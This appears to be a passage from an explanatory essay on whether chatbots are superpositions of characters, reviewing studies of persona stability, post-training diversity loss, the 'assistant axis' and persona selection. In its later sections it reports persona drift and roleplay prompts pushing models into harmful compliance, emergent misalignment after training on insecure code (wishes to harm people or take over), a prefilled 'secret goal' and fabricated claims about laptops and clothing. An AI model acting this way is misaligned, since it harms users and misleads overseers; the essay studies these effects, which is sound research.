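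A model can base its claim that it did or didn't write something on clues unrelated to authorship. Wang and colleagues found that, in longer transcripts of programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, but Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successes. In one set of transcripts, hidden formatting tags left by the testing software revealed that some messages had been planted, and removing the tags changed the results substantially.

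These tests would show little about whether a model had already chosen an object in a game of twenty questions. A model can deny that it meant to say "bread" because the word was improbable after the sentence it had read. But if "kettle" and "toaster" both fit every answer and the model gives each a reasonable probability, an experimenter could insert either word at the reveal, and the model would have little basis for denying that it had meant that word.

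## Is a character undecided in the way a hidden object is?

Twenty questions can show that a chatbot has not settled on an object, but Shanahan and colleagues draw a conclusion about characters. They have to assume that a character relates to a conversation as a hidden object, such as a kettle, does to the answers in the game. A formula from probability theory makes this assumption precise enough to examine.

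### A weighted average of speakers

Take a list of the characters who might be speaking. The probability of the next reply is

P(reply | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(reply | character, context)

where the sum runs over every character on the list. This is the weighted average described earlier, written for a whole reply instead of a single token. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) applies it to base models, with the unknown author of a text in place of the character.

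The formula is literally true of the training text, because a particular person wrote each forum post. When a chatbot answers a user, no such author exists, and the characters are a way of describing the probabilities.

Suppose a bank's chatbot could be a cautious adviser, with a weight of 70 per cent, or a bold one, with a weight of 30 per cent. When a customer asks where to put some savings, the cautious adviser recommends a deposit account 90 per cent of the time and the bold one 20 per cent. Otherwise, each recommends shares. The chance that the chatbot recommends the deposit account is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent.

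The software happens to draw the reply that recommends shares. Bayes' rule, applied as with the patient and sarcastic assistants, changes the weights to about 23 per cent for the cautious adviser and 77 per cent for the bold one. If the customer now asks about a pension, and each adviser has the same habits as before, the chance of the safe recommendation falls from 69 to about 36 per cent.

### Two characters, or one with two moods?

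The same numbers could describe a single adviser who starts 70 per cent of conversations in a careful mood and the rest in a reckless one, and whose mood lasts until the end. Every possible conversation has the same probability as before, so regenerating responses cannot distinguish the two descriptions. A third adviser has no moods but leans towards whatever advice is already in the conversation. This adviser recommends the deposit account 69 per cent of the time at first, 36 per cent after recommending shares and 84 per cent after recommending a deposit. The probabilities of the transcripts match again, as they did for the early and late players.

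A forum post, *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, describes the superposition as collapsing at every turn, when the model samples one character. This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2023 paper, because the software draws only tokens. But drawing a character according to the weights, and then a whole reply from that character, would give every reply the same probability as the formula does, so nobody could tell from the text whether such a draw had happened.

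Resampling can still rule out particular lists of characters. Suppose the two advisers were equally probable, and one recommended the deposit account 88 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The deposit account would still be the first recommendation 69 per cent of the time. After a reply recommending shares, however, the chance of a safe pension would be 57 per cent instead of 36, and a few hundred reruns would be enough to detect the difference.

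To tell characters from moods, a researcher would have to check which traits change together. Someone in a reckless mood still has the same home town and the same opinion of jazz. If the chatbot also describes a different childhood and different politics in the runs where it recommends shares, it is natural to speak of two characters, but if only its appetite for risk changes, "mood" is the better word. Many cases would fall in between, and the formula does not help to classify them.

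The formula also allows a list of one character, whose habits are exactly the model's own probabilities. The sum then has a single term and is true of any model. The formula is testable only once someone has fixed the list and specified how each character talks.

### Is the average inside the network?

The formula doesn't require the network to calculate it. *R²A* (2026) divides a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and acting it out. It calls this a functional decomposition and doesn't require a separate module for either part.

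Some critics of the simulator picture doubt that anything like simulation happens inside the network. When people imitate someone else, they do a great deal that isn't simulation. An actor thinks about the period in which the play is set, and someone solving a problem in another person's voice may solve it in the ordinary way and then reword the solution. Defenders answer that "simulation" refers to the text as it grows token by token, and that they are claiming almost nothing about the internal process.

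There is direct evidence that networks represent traits. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a trait. Pushing the activations along it makes the model's text show more of that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied four traits and found such directions very early in the pretraining of two base models, within the first 0.22 per cent for one of them, OLMo-3. These early directions still largely worked for steering the models after post-training.

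A direction for a trait gives a single value rather than a list of characters with weights. A halfway value for rudeness might correspond to an even chance of a rude or a polite character, or to one character who is mildly rude. Sampling several replies would help distinguish these cases, because the first would produce some very rude replies and some very polite ones, while the second would produce mild rudeness nearly every time.

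An average score can't distinguish consistent replies from mixed ones. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines how strongly a model expresses a persona as the average score over its sampled replies. Ten replies that all score 5 have the same average as ten that split evenly between 0 and 10. The measure suits a paper about suppressing a persona, but a study of superposition needs to measure the spread of the scores.

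### Differences between a character and a kettle

In twenty questions, the object stays hidden until the end, and five yes-or-no answers can at best narrow the possibilities to a thirty-second of the original number. A character shows in every sentence, through vocabulary, jokes, patience and what it chooses to mention. Those sentences stay in the context and help fix the character, much as the sealed note that Shanahan and colleagues suggested would fix the object. If a chatbot has been sarcastic for ten replies, its later replies will tend to be sarcastic too. After a long conversation, the character should therefore be much more settled than the object, even in a bare chat.

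The instruction to think of an object also deliberately leaves the choice open, whereas a dialogue prompt describes the character the developers want, and post-training favours one manner over others. Arguing from the kettle to the assistant therefore means applying a conclusion about something nobody specified to something people have worked hard to specify.

Objects are also clearly distinct from one another. If one reply names a kettle and the next a toaster, the user can see that the object has changed. There is no such boundary between a patient assistant and a slightly less patient one, and a patient person can snap once without becoming someone else. Someone must therefore decide how much difference counts before we can say whether two regenerated replies come from different characters.

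The comparison is also weak when it comes to asking the chatbot to reveal its choice. Naming a kettle fully settles which object the chatbot chose, but a chatbot's description of its own personality can disagree with how it behaves, and experiments show that it often does.

### What happens when researchers rerun the same prompt?

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, told seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to play a person with strong, moderate or slight signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In a fourth condition, the models got no such instruction. In each of 50 separate runs, the model wrote about a working day and filled in a questionnaire about its own symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models then rated the written accounts on a matching scale without seeing the instructions. Five psychologists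 rated a sample of 20 accounts and largely agreed with the models' ratings.

| Instruction | Self-report: average (standard deviation) | Observers' rating: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 29.0 (2.6) | 20.0 (2.7) |
| Moderate signs | 18.5 (4.0) | 15.6 (3.8) |
| Slight signs | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.4 (1.9) |
| None given | 14.7 (4.5) | 2.2 (1.8) |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute about 92 per cent of the variation in self-reports to the assigned persona and only about 7 per cent to differences between runs with the same settings. The first figure is so large partly because they chose very different personas. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the 7 per cent corresponds to a typical deviation of about three points on the 36-point scale. This modest spread looks more like one character varying somewhat between runs than like a game of twenty questions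 in which the hidden object changes from run to run.

Self-reports varied most when the model had no persona to play, as the superposition picture would predict. But that result pools seven models with different averages, which adds to the variation. Without a persona, the standard deviation was only 0.9 for Claude's self-reports and 6.3 for DeepSeek's, so how much a bare prompt leaves open depends heavily on the model.

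The last row also shows that models without a persona reported moderate symptoms, but the observers found almost none in their writing. A model has no working day to remember, so the models presumably made up their answers to the questionnaire, just as a chatbot makes up a kettle. If such answers changed between runs, that would be weak evidence that a different character was speaking.

In a second experiment, each model talked to a neutral listener for 18 turns and filled in the questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18. The self-reports hardly changed, but the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the strong persona and 2.4 for the moderate one, so the models kept describing the character they had been given while showing it less over time.

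Differences between conversations with identical instructions accounted for 5.5 per cent of the variation in self-reports, and about 2.6 per cent after the analysis allowed for every listed factor. So if one conversation produced slightly higher scores than another, its scores tended to stay higher. This fits the idea that early text narrows what follows, although a model that had its earlier questionnaire answers in context might have repeated them.

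*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found even less variation between runs. For 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. But the scores rose over a neutral conversation of nine exchanges for four of the five models tested. A neutral conversation gives little evidence about which patient is speaking, so a rule that only reweights characters by evidence would not obviously predict a rise. The models may have drifted for some other reason.

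Other studies have found much larger differences between runs. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gave personality questionnaires to four models 100 times each. Neuroticism scores had a standard deviation of about 3.8 points for the small model Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8 points for DeepSeek (variances of 14.6 and 3.2). The study contrasts this with the highly stable scores of people who take such a test twice, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because people can remember the first test.

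Three features of these studies limit what they can show about characters:

- Temperature affects the result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a model at temperature 0 gives almost perfectly repeatable scores. Such repeatability no more shows a settled personality than it shows a chosen kettle.
- Some questionnaire answers fit no character at all. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023), 10 of 15 models did about as well as chance, or worse, at giving consistent answers when the researchers negated a question. Someone who agrees both that they are talkative and that they are not has misread a question, and the scatter from such answers says little about personality. The models were those of 2023, and the larger ones did better.
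- Averaging can hide the variation. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which every model's personality type became consistent across different orders of the answer options after 30 assessments. The average of a fixed mixture also settles down, however varied the individual runs are.

A more informative test would check whether answers vary together within a run. The bank's chatbot in the example recommends shares in answer to a single question 31 per cent of the time. If the software drew each recommendation independently, it would recommend shares in answer to both of two questions in one conversation about 10 per cent of the time. If the same one of two advisers answered both questions, the figure would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 20 per cent. This gap would show that something persists through the conversation, though it could be a mood or the text itself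 rather than a character. The closest match to the original game would be to hold a conversation, regenerate its last reply many times, and then ask several unrelated questions after each version.

### Does a change of context mean a change of character?

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, tested how much a model's stated values depend on irrelevant text. They gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 questionnaires about personal and cultural values after short conversations about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. In other versions, they wrote the questions as computer code or preceded them with a Wikipedia paragraph about a style of music.

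These changes produced statistically significant shifts in nearly all the values. The model scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar, and lower on benevolence when the question looked like C++ code than when it looked like a chat. Kovač and colleagues report that the shifts were often much bigger than those psychologists have found in people over years of early adulthood. They conclude that a language model should be described as "a superposition of perspectives" rather than as an individual with values of its own.

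The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so despite the name, the experiment didn't resample anything. They repeated each questionnaire with the answer options in 50 different orders and compared answers across different contexts, whereas regeneration compares replies to the same context. In their account, a prompt collapses the superposition to a single perspective, while for Shanahan and colleagues many characters remain after the prompt. A model with exactly one definite character for each context could have produced all of their results.

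The experiment used a separate conversation for each question, so the model never saw its earlier answers. People filling in a questionnaire remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, which may explain part of the difference between them and GPT-3.5. The experiment still shows that, at least for this early model, values stated in one context are a poor guide to those stated in another.

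*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticises arguments that language models lack mental capacities because they fail when a task changes slightly. The paper doesn't discuss superposition, but much of its criticism also applies to the argument that a chatbot's unsteady answers show there is no individual there. A failure counts against a capacity only if lacking that capacity explains the failure better than anything else does. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive tokens instead of letters, and people who know the story of Noah still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Similarly, a chatbot might have a fairly steady character that an oddly formatted question disturbs.

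Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that two explanations compete only if accepting one means rejecting the other. A neuroscientist's explanation of a friend's remark doesn't show that the friend said it for no reason. Likewise, software drawing a reply at random from a set of probabilities doesn't by itself show that no single character was speaking.

### Can one character be undecided?

In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that a chatbot's character is real and has a mind, in the modest sense that users need to attribute beliefs and desires to it to predict the conversation. They take no position on consciousness. Their main example is a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. The queen exists in the imagined world the players share. Both keep track of what she wants, and Roberta can't make her do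 just anything without spoiling the game. They argue that the same queen would continue if a language model took over from Roberta with the full transcript.

Much about the queen is undecided, because Roberta can still surprise Callum. Keeling and Street count this in her favour. A reader can't learn from the book what Frodo would do in a situation Tolkien never described, but the queen can respond to anything the bard does. A single character can therefore have an open future, which people tend to overlook when they reason from the kettle to the assistant.

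In a footnote to their paper, they accept that someone could use superposition to argue that characters are an illusion. They reply that this argument wrongly places characters inside the model, when the user and the model create them together, and they leave the full discussion to other work. The reply changes where the character is located but doesn't show that there is only one. If a transcript fits both a queen who is cruel throughout and one who is secretly kind, Callum's private belief that she is cruel doesn't determine which she is, just as a user's private suspicion that the object is a kettle doesn't make it one. His belief can influence the model only through what he writes.

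David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, also locates the character in the conversation. According to the Simons Foundation's announcement of his seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies these quasi-agents with virtual entities tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post about his view, adds that there is one lasting interlocutor only if the persona stays consistent enough throughout the conversation. That makes the question one of degree, which studies like that of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues can help to answer. If a user regenerates a reply and continues both versions, Chalmers's account seems to imply two conversations with a shared past, whether or not the character was settled before they separated.

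### The film that doesn't exist

Critics have also found replies that seem to fit no plausible character. One critic asked ChatGPT to review invented films in the voices of famously truthful characters, and it wrote reviews full of confident detail, though a truthful character would have admitted to never having heard of the films. In the critic's view, simple text prediction explains this better, because people who haven't seen a film rarely write about it, so the training text contains many opinions and few admissions of ignorance.

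Defenders can answer that the model was portraying a truthful person in a world where the film exists. One of them concedes that almost any reply can be reinterpreted this way, and recommends treating the simulator picture as one source of ideas among several. This matters for the formula because anyone who can add a new character to the list after each surprising reply can explain every reply, and the list then predicts nothing. The picture is more informative when its user fixes the list beforehand and predicts, for example, that a truthful character will admit ignorance. In this case that prediction failed.

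### What kind of claim did Shanahan intend?

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, responds to readers who took an earlier paper of his to mean that chatbots are only text predictors. He is concerned with how people use words, in the spirit of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and dislikes claims about what things fundamentally are. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for them, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. A simple chatbot can't go and check whether a pot is full of water, for example. He thinks the word fits better as systems gain sight, tools and bodies.

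The note is about the earlier paper and mentions the role-play paper only in a footnote, as a way of using human terms more safely. Its approach still helps with the step from objects to characters, because the 2023 paper words its claims about them differently. The chatbot "never actually commits to a single object", but it only "can be thought of" as never committing to a single role. The first claim is a prediction about what happens when someone regenerates the answer, while the second reads more naturally as advice on how to describe chatbots. Shanahan was still using that description in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), where he put it to Claude in conversation.

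How useful this advice is depends on the model and the context. Thinking of several characters helps when a prompt leaves DeepSeek's descriptions of itself scattered over much of a scale. For simulated patients who give the same answer in all 50 runs, assuming one character is simpler and predicts the answers just as well.

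## Does the picture fit assistants trained to be one character?

Shanahan and colleagues focused on base models, but they already noted in 2023 that the usual post-training methods could make a model less creative. Developers have since done much more post-training, which Marks and colleagues say grew substantially in 2025. A commercial chatbot now starts every conversation with a name, a manner and a range of requests it will refuse, so it is unclear how many possible characters are left for the conversation to rule out.

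### How much variety post-training removes

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing with a branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step:

B = exp(H / N)

N is the number of tokens in the reply and H is the entropy over possible replies, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when only one reply is possible and grows as the probability spreads over more replies. B would be 2 if every step were an even choice between two tokens, and about 1.2 if one of the two had about 95 per cent of the probability at every step.

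In the Llama models tested, the base versions usually had branching factors two to five times as high as the post-trained versions. The gap was widest over the first few tokens, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its post-trained version. Over 100 tokens, even a branching factor of 1.2 amounts to a choice between about 80 million equally likely replies, though most would presumably differ only in phrasing. The measure counts possible texts, many of which could come from the same speaker.

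The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random text characters, which gives the model no speaker to identify. So the range of likely next tokens can narrow without the range of possible speakers narrowing.

Comparing whole replies comes closer to the question about characters. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers released the intermediate versions as well as the final ones. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and estimated how many of the 16 differed in meaning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten replies from Qwen3-14B and ten from its base model to each of 200 questions, and grouped replies that shared many word pairs.

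*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used a game that resembles twenty questions. In each round, a Llama 3.1 model picked one of seven hiding places, and a seeker who could read the model's probabilities looked in the most likely one.

| Measure | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible next tokens at the start of a reply (Llama, widest gap) | 12 | 1.2 |
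| Replies that differ in meaning, out of 16 (Olmo 3 7B) | about 3.4 | about 1.8 |
| Groups of similarly worded replies, out of 10 (Qwen3-14B) | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Rounds in which the seeker finds the model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 24.5% | 69.0% |

Some forum writers take this kind of narrowing as evidence that post-trained models are no longer predictors in the old sense. A base model spreads its probability over the continuations that are still possible, but they say a post-trained model puts nearly all of it on the top token. They suspect such a model will be bad at planning or simulation, because a process that follows only one option fails whenever that option is wrong.

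The hide-and-seek result supports a weaker version of this argument. The seeker always looked in the most probable place, so that place must have had about 69 per cent of the probability on average for the post-trained model and about 25 per cent for the base model. If the rest were spread evenly over the other six places, two regenerated choices would differ about 51 per cent of the time for the post-trained model and about 84 per cent for the base model. Post-training therefore makes the regeneration test less sensitive, as the 97 to 3 split between dog and cat did, but doesn't make it useless.

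West and Potts also asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Meta's post-trained version of Llama gave 7 most of the time. The base model's answers were spread much more evenly, though 7 was already the most common. In this case post-training exaggerated a leaning the model had picked up from human text.

### Less variety from the same speaker

Some of the lost variety has nothing to do with character. Wrong answers vary more than right ones, so a model that makes fewer errors gives fewer different replies. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo base model answered correctly in 56 per cent of single attempts, and the version trained to reason in 93 per cent. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop in variety remained on a programming test and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

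Errors can't explain the loss of variety in stories. Of sixteen stories from the base model, about seven really differed, compared with fewer than three of sixteen from either of the two main post-trained versions. The reasoning model told much the same story in more varied wording, which rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the measure used. An automatic judge still preferred the post-trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found a similar trade-off in Llama-3-8B, whose base version was 3.15 times as varied while the post-trained version scored 5.95 times higher for quality.

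Questions about contested values bear more directly on character. On these, the Olmo reasoning model's answers varied 78 per cent less in meaning than the base model's. But a separate test, which checks whether one reply contradicts another, still found more contradiction than agreement among them. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or was incoherent. If it was expressing several points of view, training had made the assistant's style consistent but not its opinions.

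How much variety a model loses depends on the training method and the data. Versions of Olmo that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning, while versions that first learned from example replies kept 34 to 38 per cent. The example replies for the reasoning version came from only two other models, and that stage alone removed 62 per cent of the variety. Switching off the reasoning trace did not restore it, so the narrowing was in the network's weights.

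All these figures come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, which gives some reason to expect commercial assistants to be even less varied.

### Three descriptions of what is left

All of these figures are compatible with the 2023 picture if the distribution over characters is much narrower. Shanahan's later papers still describe chatbots in general as playing a set of characters. Marks and colleagues give a strict version of this view, in which each training example is evidence about who is speaking, and training raises the weight of the characters who would have produced it.

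The patient and sarcastic assistants, which start with weights of 90 and 10 per cent, show how this would work. Ten training replies with no cutting remark would reduce the sarcastic assistant's weight to less than one in a thousand. Three cutting remarks in a later conversation would then raise it to about 87 per cent. A narrow distribution can therefore look exactly like one character until the context contains strong evidence for another. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

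On the persona selection account, a base model learns to simulate many people, fictional figures and machines, and post-training then picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines its humour, preferences and beliefs. Users deal mainly with the Assistant, and can predict the chatbot's behaviour by asking what such a character would do. The account allows for uncertainty about the Assistant's traits, so it differs mostly in emphasis from the picture of a narrow distribution over characters. It leaves open whether anything besides the character has goals. The network could be anything from an alien mind that wears the Assistant as a mask to something like an operating system, with no goals of its own, on which the Assistant runs.

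Several forum posts argue that a trained assistant has become more than a role. According to *On the functional self of LLMs*, a base model has no reason to identify with any of the writers it imitates, but a post-trained model acquires beliefs about itself, stops predicting whoever might have written the context, and settles into consistent patterns of behaviour. *The Artificial Self* compares a model's possible self-descriptions to a landscape, in which incoherent descriptions are unstable and others are stable.

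*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, whose writer has moved away from the role-play view, reports an exchange on this point between David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection paper. Lindsey asked what would make the Assistant different from a model's impression of John F. Kennedy. Post-training might have given the Assistant a special status, but he thought this was an empirical question and that much of the evidence challenged it. The difference might instead be that Kennedy existed outside the model and the Assistant never did, so the model has no original to misrepresent.

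### Was the assistant already in the base model?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the model's activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from its activations when it answered in its default manner. They call the resulting direction in the activations the assistant axis. Reviewers and consultants lie towards one end of it, and bards and ghosts towards the other.

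They also worked out the directions along which the roles differed most, leaving the default assistant out of the calculation. On the main direction, the default assistant was 3 per cent of the way in from one end of the range. On the other leading directions, it was much nearer the middle.

Pushing the activations away from the assistant end changed how the models described themselves. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it ordinarily replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

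The same direction also works in the base versions of these models, which have had no training as assistants. Pushing Gemma's and Llama's base models towards the assistant end made them complete "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. This favours persona selection, since post-training seems to have moved the model towards a character the base model already had rather than building one from nothing.

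Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different experiment. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write replies, and whenever it gave no next token a high probability, a much smaller post-trained model supplied one word. Most of these words came near the start of the reply, and the branching factor then fell quickly. They conclude that the base model could already produce continuations with little branching, and that a few words in an assistant's style are enough to elicit them. But the experiment concerns the style of a reply, and a polite opening such as "Sure" fits many characters.

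Marks and colleagues caution that, when researchers look inside a network, features that survive from the base model may be easier to interpret with current methods than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers would tend to find the features the assistant inherited and miss the new ones.

### What happens outside the assistant's turn?

If the assistant is a role, its traits should disappear when the model is writing something else, and often they do. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model treated the request as data in a programmer's notebook file and continued with lines of technical settings, much as a base model would.

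Their coin-flip experiment gave a less clear-cut result. A user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a harmless dice problem if a coin came up heads, and a request for a program to poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the next word was still part of the user's message. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it tended to favour whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the base model gave each result about an even chance.

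This is some of the best evidence that post-training has changed the model itself and not only one character it plays, because the Assistant wasn't speaking. But the conversations used in post-training presumably contain far more dice problems than poisoning programs, so the model might expect heads because it has learned what usually comes up in them, not because it prefers that outcome.

Refusals also occur outside dialogue. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject. Each such exception weakens the claim that the assistant's traits belong only to a character. A defender of persona selection can still treat this one as a filter added to the simulation, which screens the text without having goals.

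### How far does the assistant drift?

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. During coding and writing tasks, the models being tested stayed within their usual range on the assistant axis. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's own nature, they drifted a long way towards the other end. All three did this, whichever AI played the user.

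In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen began cautiously but became less so, though nobody had asked it to play a different part. By the end, when the simulated user mentioned that relatives were worried, the model replied that the user was not losing touch with reality.

The drift seems to depend heavily on the user's latest message, whose meaning accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. But their regression used only the message as a predictor, and the messages in one conversation tend to be about the same thing, so the figures don't rule out a gradual build-up.

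Position on the axis partly predicts behaviour. The researchers gave models a role and an innocent question, then followed with a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon tended to be dangerous.

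More direct pressure moved the models much further. Harmful questions alone got harmful replies 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time. Adding instructions to play a character likely to comply raised this to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent. The researchers then limited the drift by resetting the activations whenever they moved too far from the assistant end. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on general tests.

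One of their conversations comes close to the missing experiment, in which a user would regenerate a reply and get a different character. The opening message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information for illegal trades, and the model answered several requests for unethical help in that role. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research, and the activations returned to the assistant's usual range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the regenerated replies, although it had complied every time earlier in the conversation.

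A narrow distribution explains this well, since the broker and the assistant could each have had about half the weight at that point. But a single character with an unreliable conscience would explain the same numbers, unless the answers to unrelated questions also split in two.

The drift results count against the idea that post-training makes the assistant's traits as firm as a person's. People do behave unlike themselves under emotional pressure, but few will give real help with a crime because someone has asked them to play a part. However, models also tend to return to the assistant as a default. Practical questions brought Qwen back from the broker to the assistant, and the signs of an assigned personality faded over a neutral conversation in experiments by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant.

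These were simulated users, and the three models were neither frontier models nor trained to reason. Commercial assistants may hold their position better.

### What narrow training changes

Developers can also change the assistant by further training, sometimes much more than they intend. Marks and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code.

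Persona selection gives a natural explanation. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so each training example raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious. The same reasoning predicts that changing the prompts should prevent the effect. When researchers trained on the same insecure code but rewrote the requests to ask for it openly, the broad change did not appear. A rule that training simply strengthens whatever the model does would not predict this difference, because the code was the same in both cases.

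Studies of the network's internals support the same conclusion. Researchers studying GPT-4o found a feature, a recurring pattern in the activations, whose strength largely controlled the misaligned behaviour. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned. Researchers working on persona vectors have found that prompts and training shift a model's activations along the same directions.

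A model can learn facts about a character and then act on them. Researchers trained one on many sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without any examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This is easier to explain if the model treats the assistant as a character it knows about than if post-training has turned the assistant's traits into reflexes. Someone who thinks the model has a self could reply that people also act on what they believe about themselves.

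The findings about narrow training therefore favour persona selection, though the narrow distribution fits them almost as well. They also show that a steady assistant may not stay steady if it is trained further, since a modest amount of new text about one subject can change how it behaves on all the others.

### A steady assistant with nothing in mind

The models that failed to keep a secret object in researchers' tests, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been through post-training. However much that training had shaped their manner, it had not made them hold a particular object in mind.

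Post-training adjusts the network's weights, which every conversation shares. This works well for a character, which developers want to be the same for every user. In twenty questions, however, it can only make the model favour a particular secret object, such as "planet", in every game.

So a chatbot can have a consistent manner without having settled on an object in twenty questions. Shanahan and colleagues' conclusion about the character would need separate evidence, such as the replies about the fake passport.

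Some facts about the assistant are like the kettle, however. When experimenters started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in arguments about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had given it that goal. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Training had settled how these assistants talk, and mostly what they refuse to do, but it had not given them a laptop, clothes or a secret goal, so they made these up when the conversation called for them.
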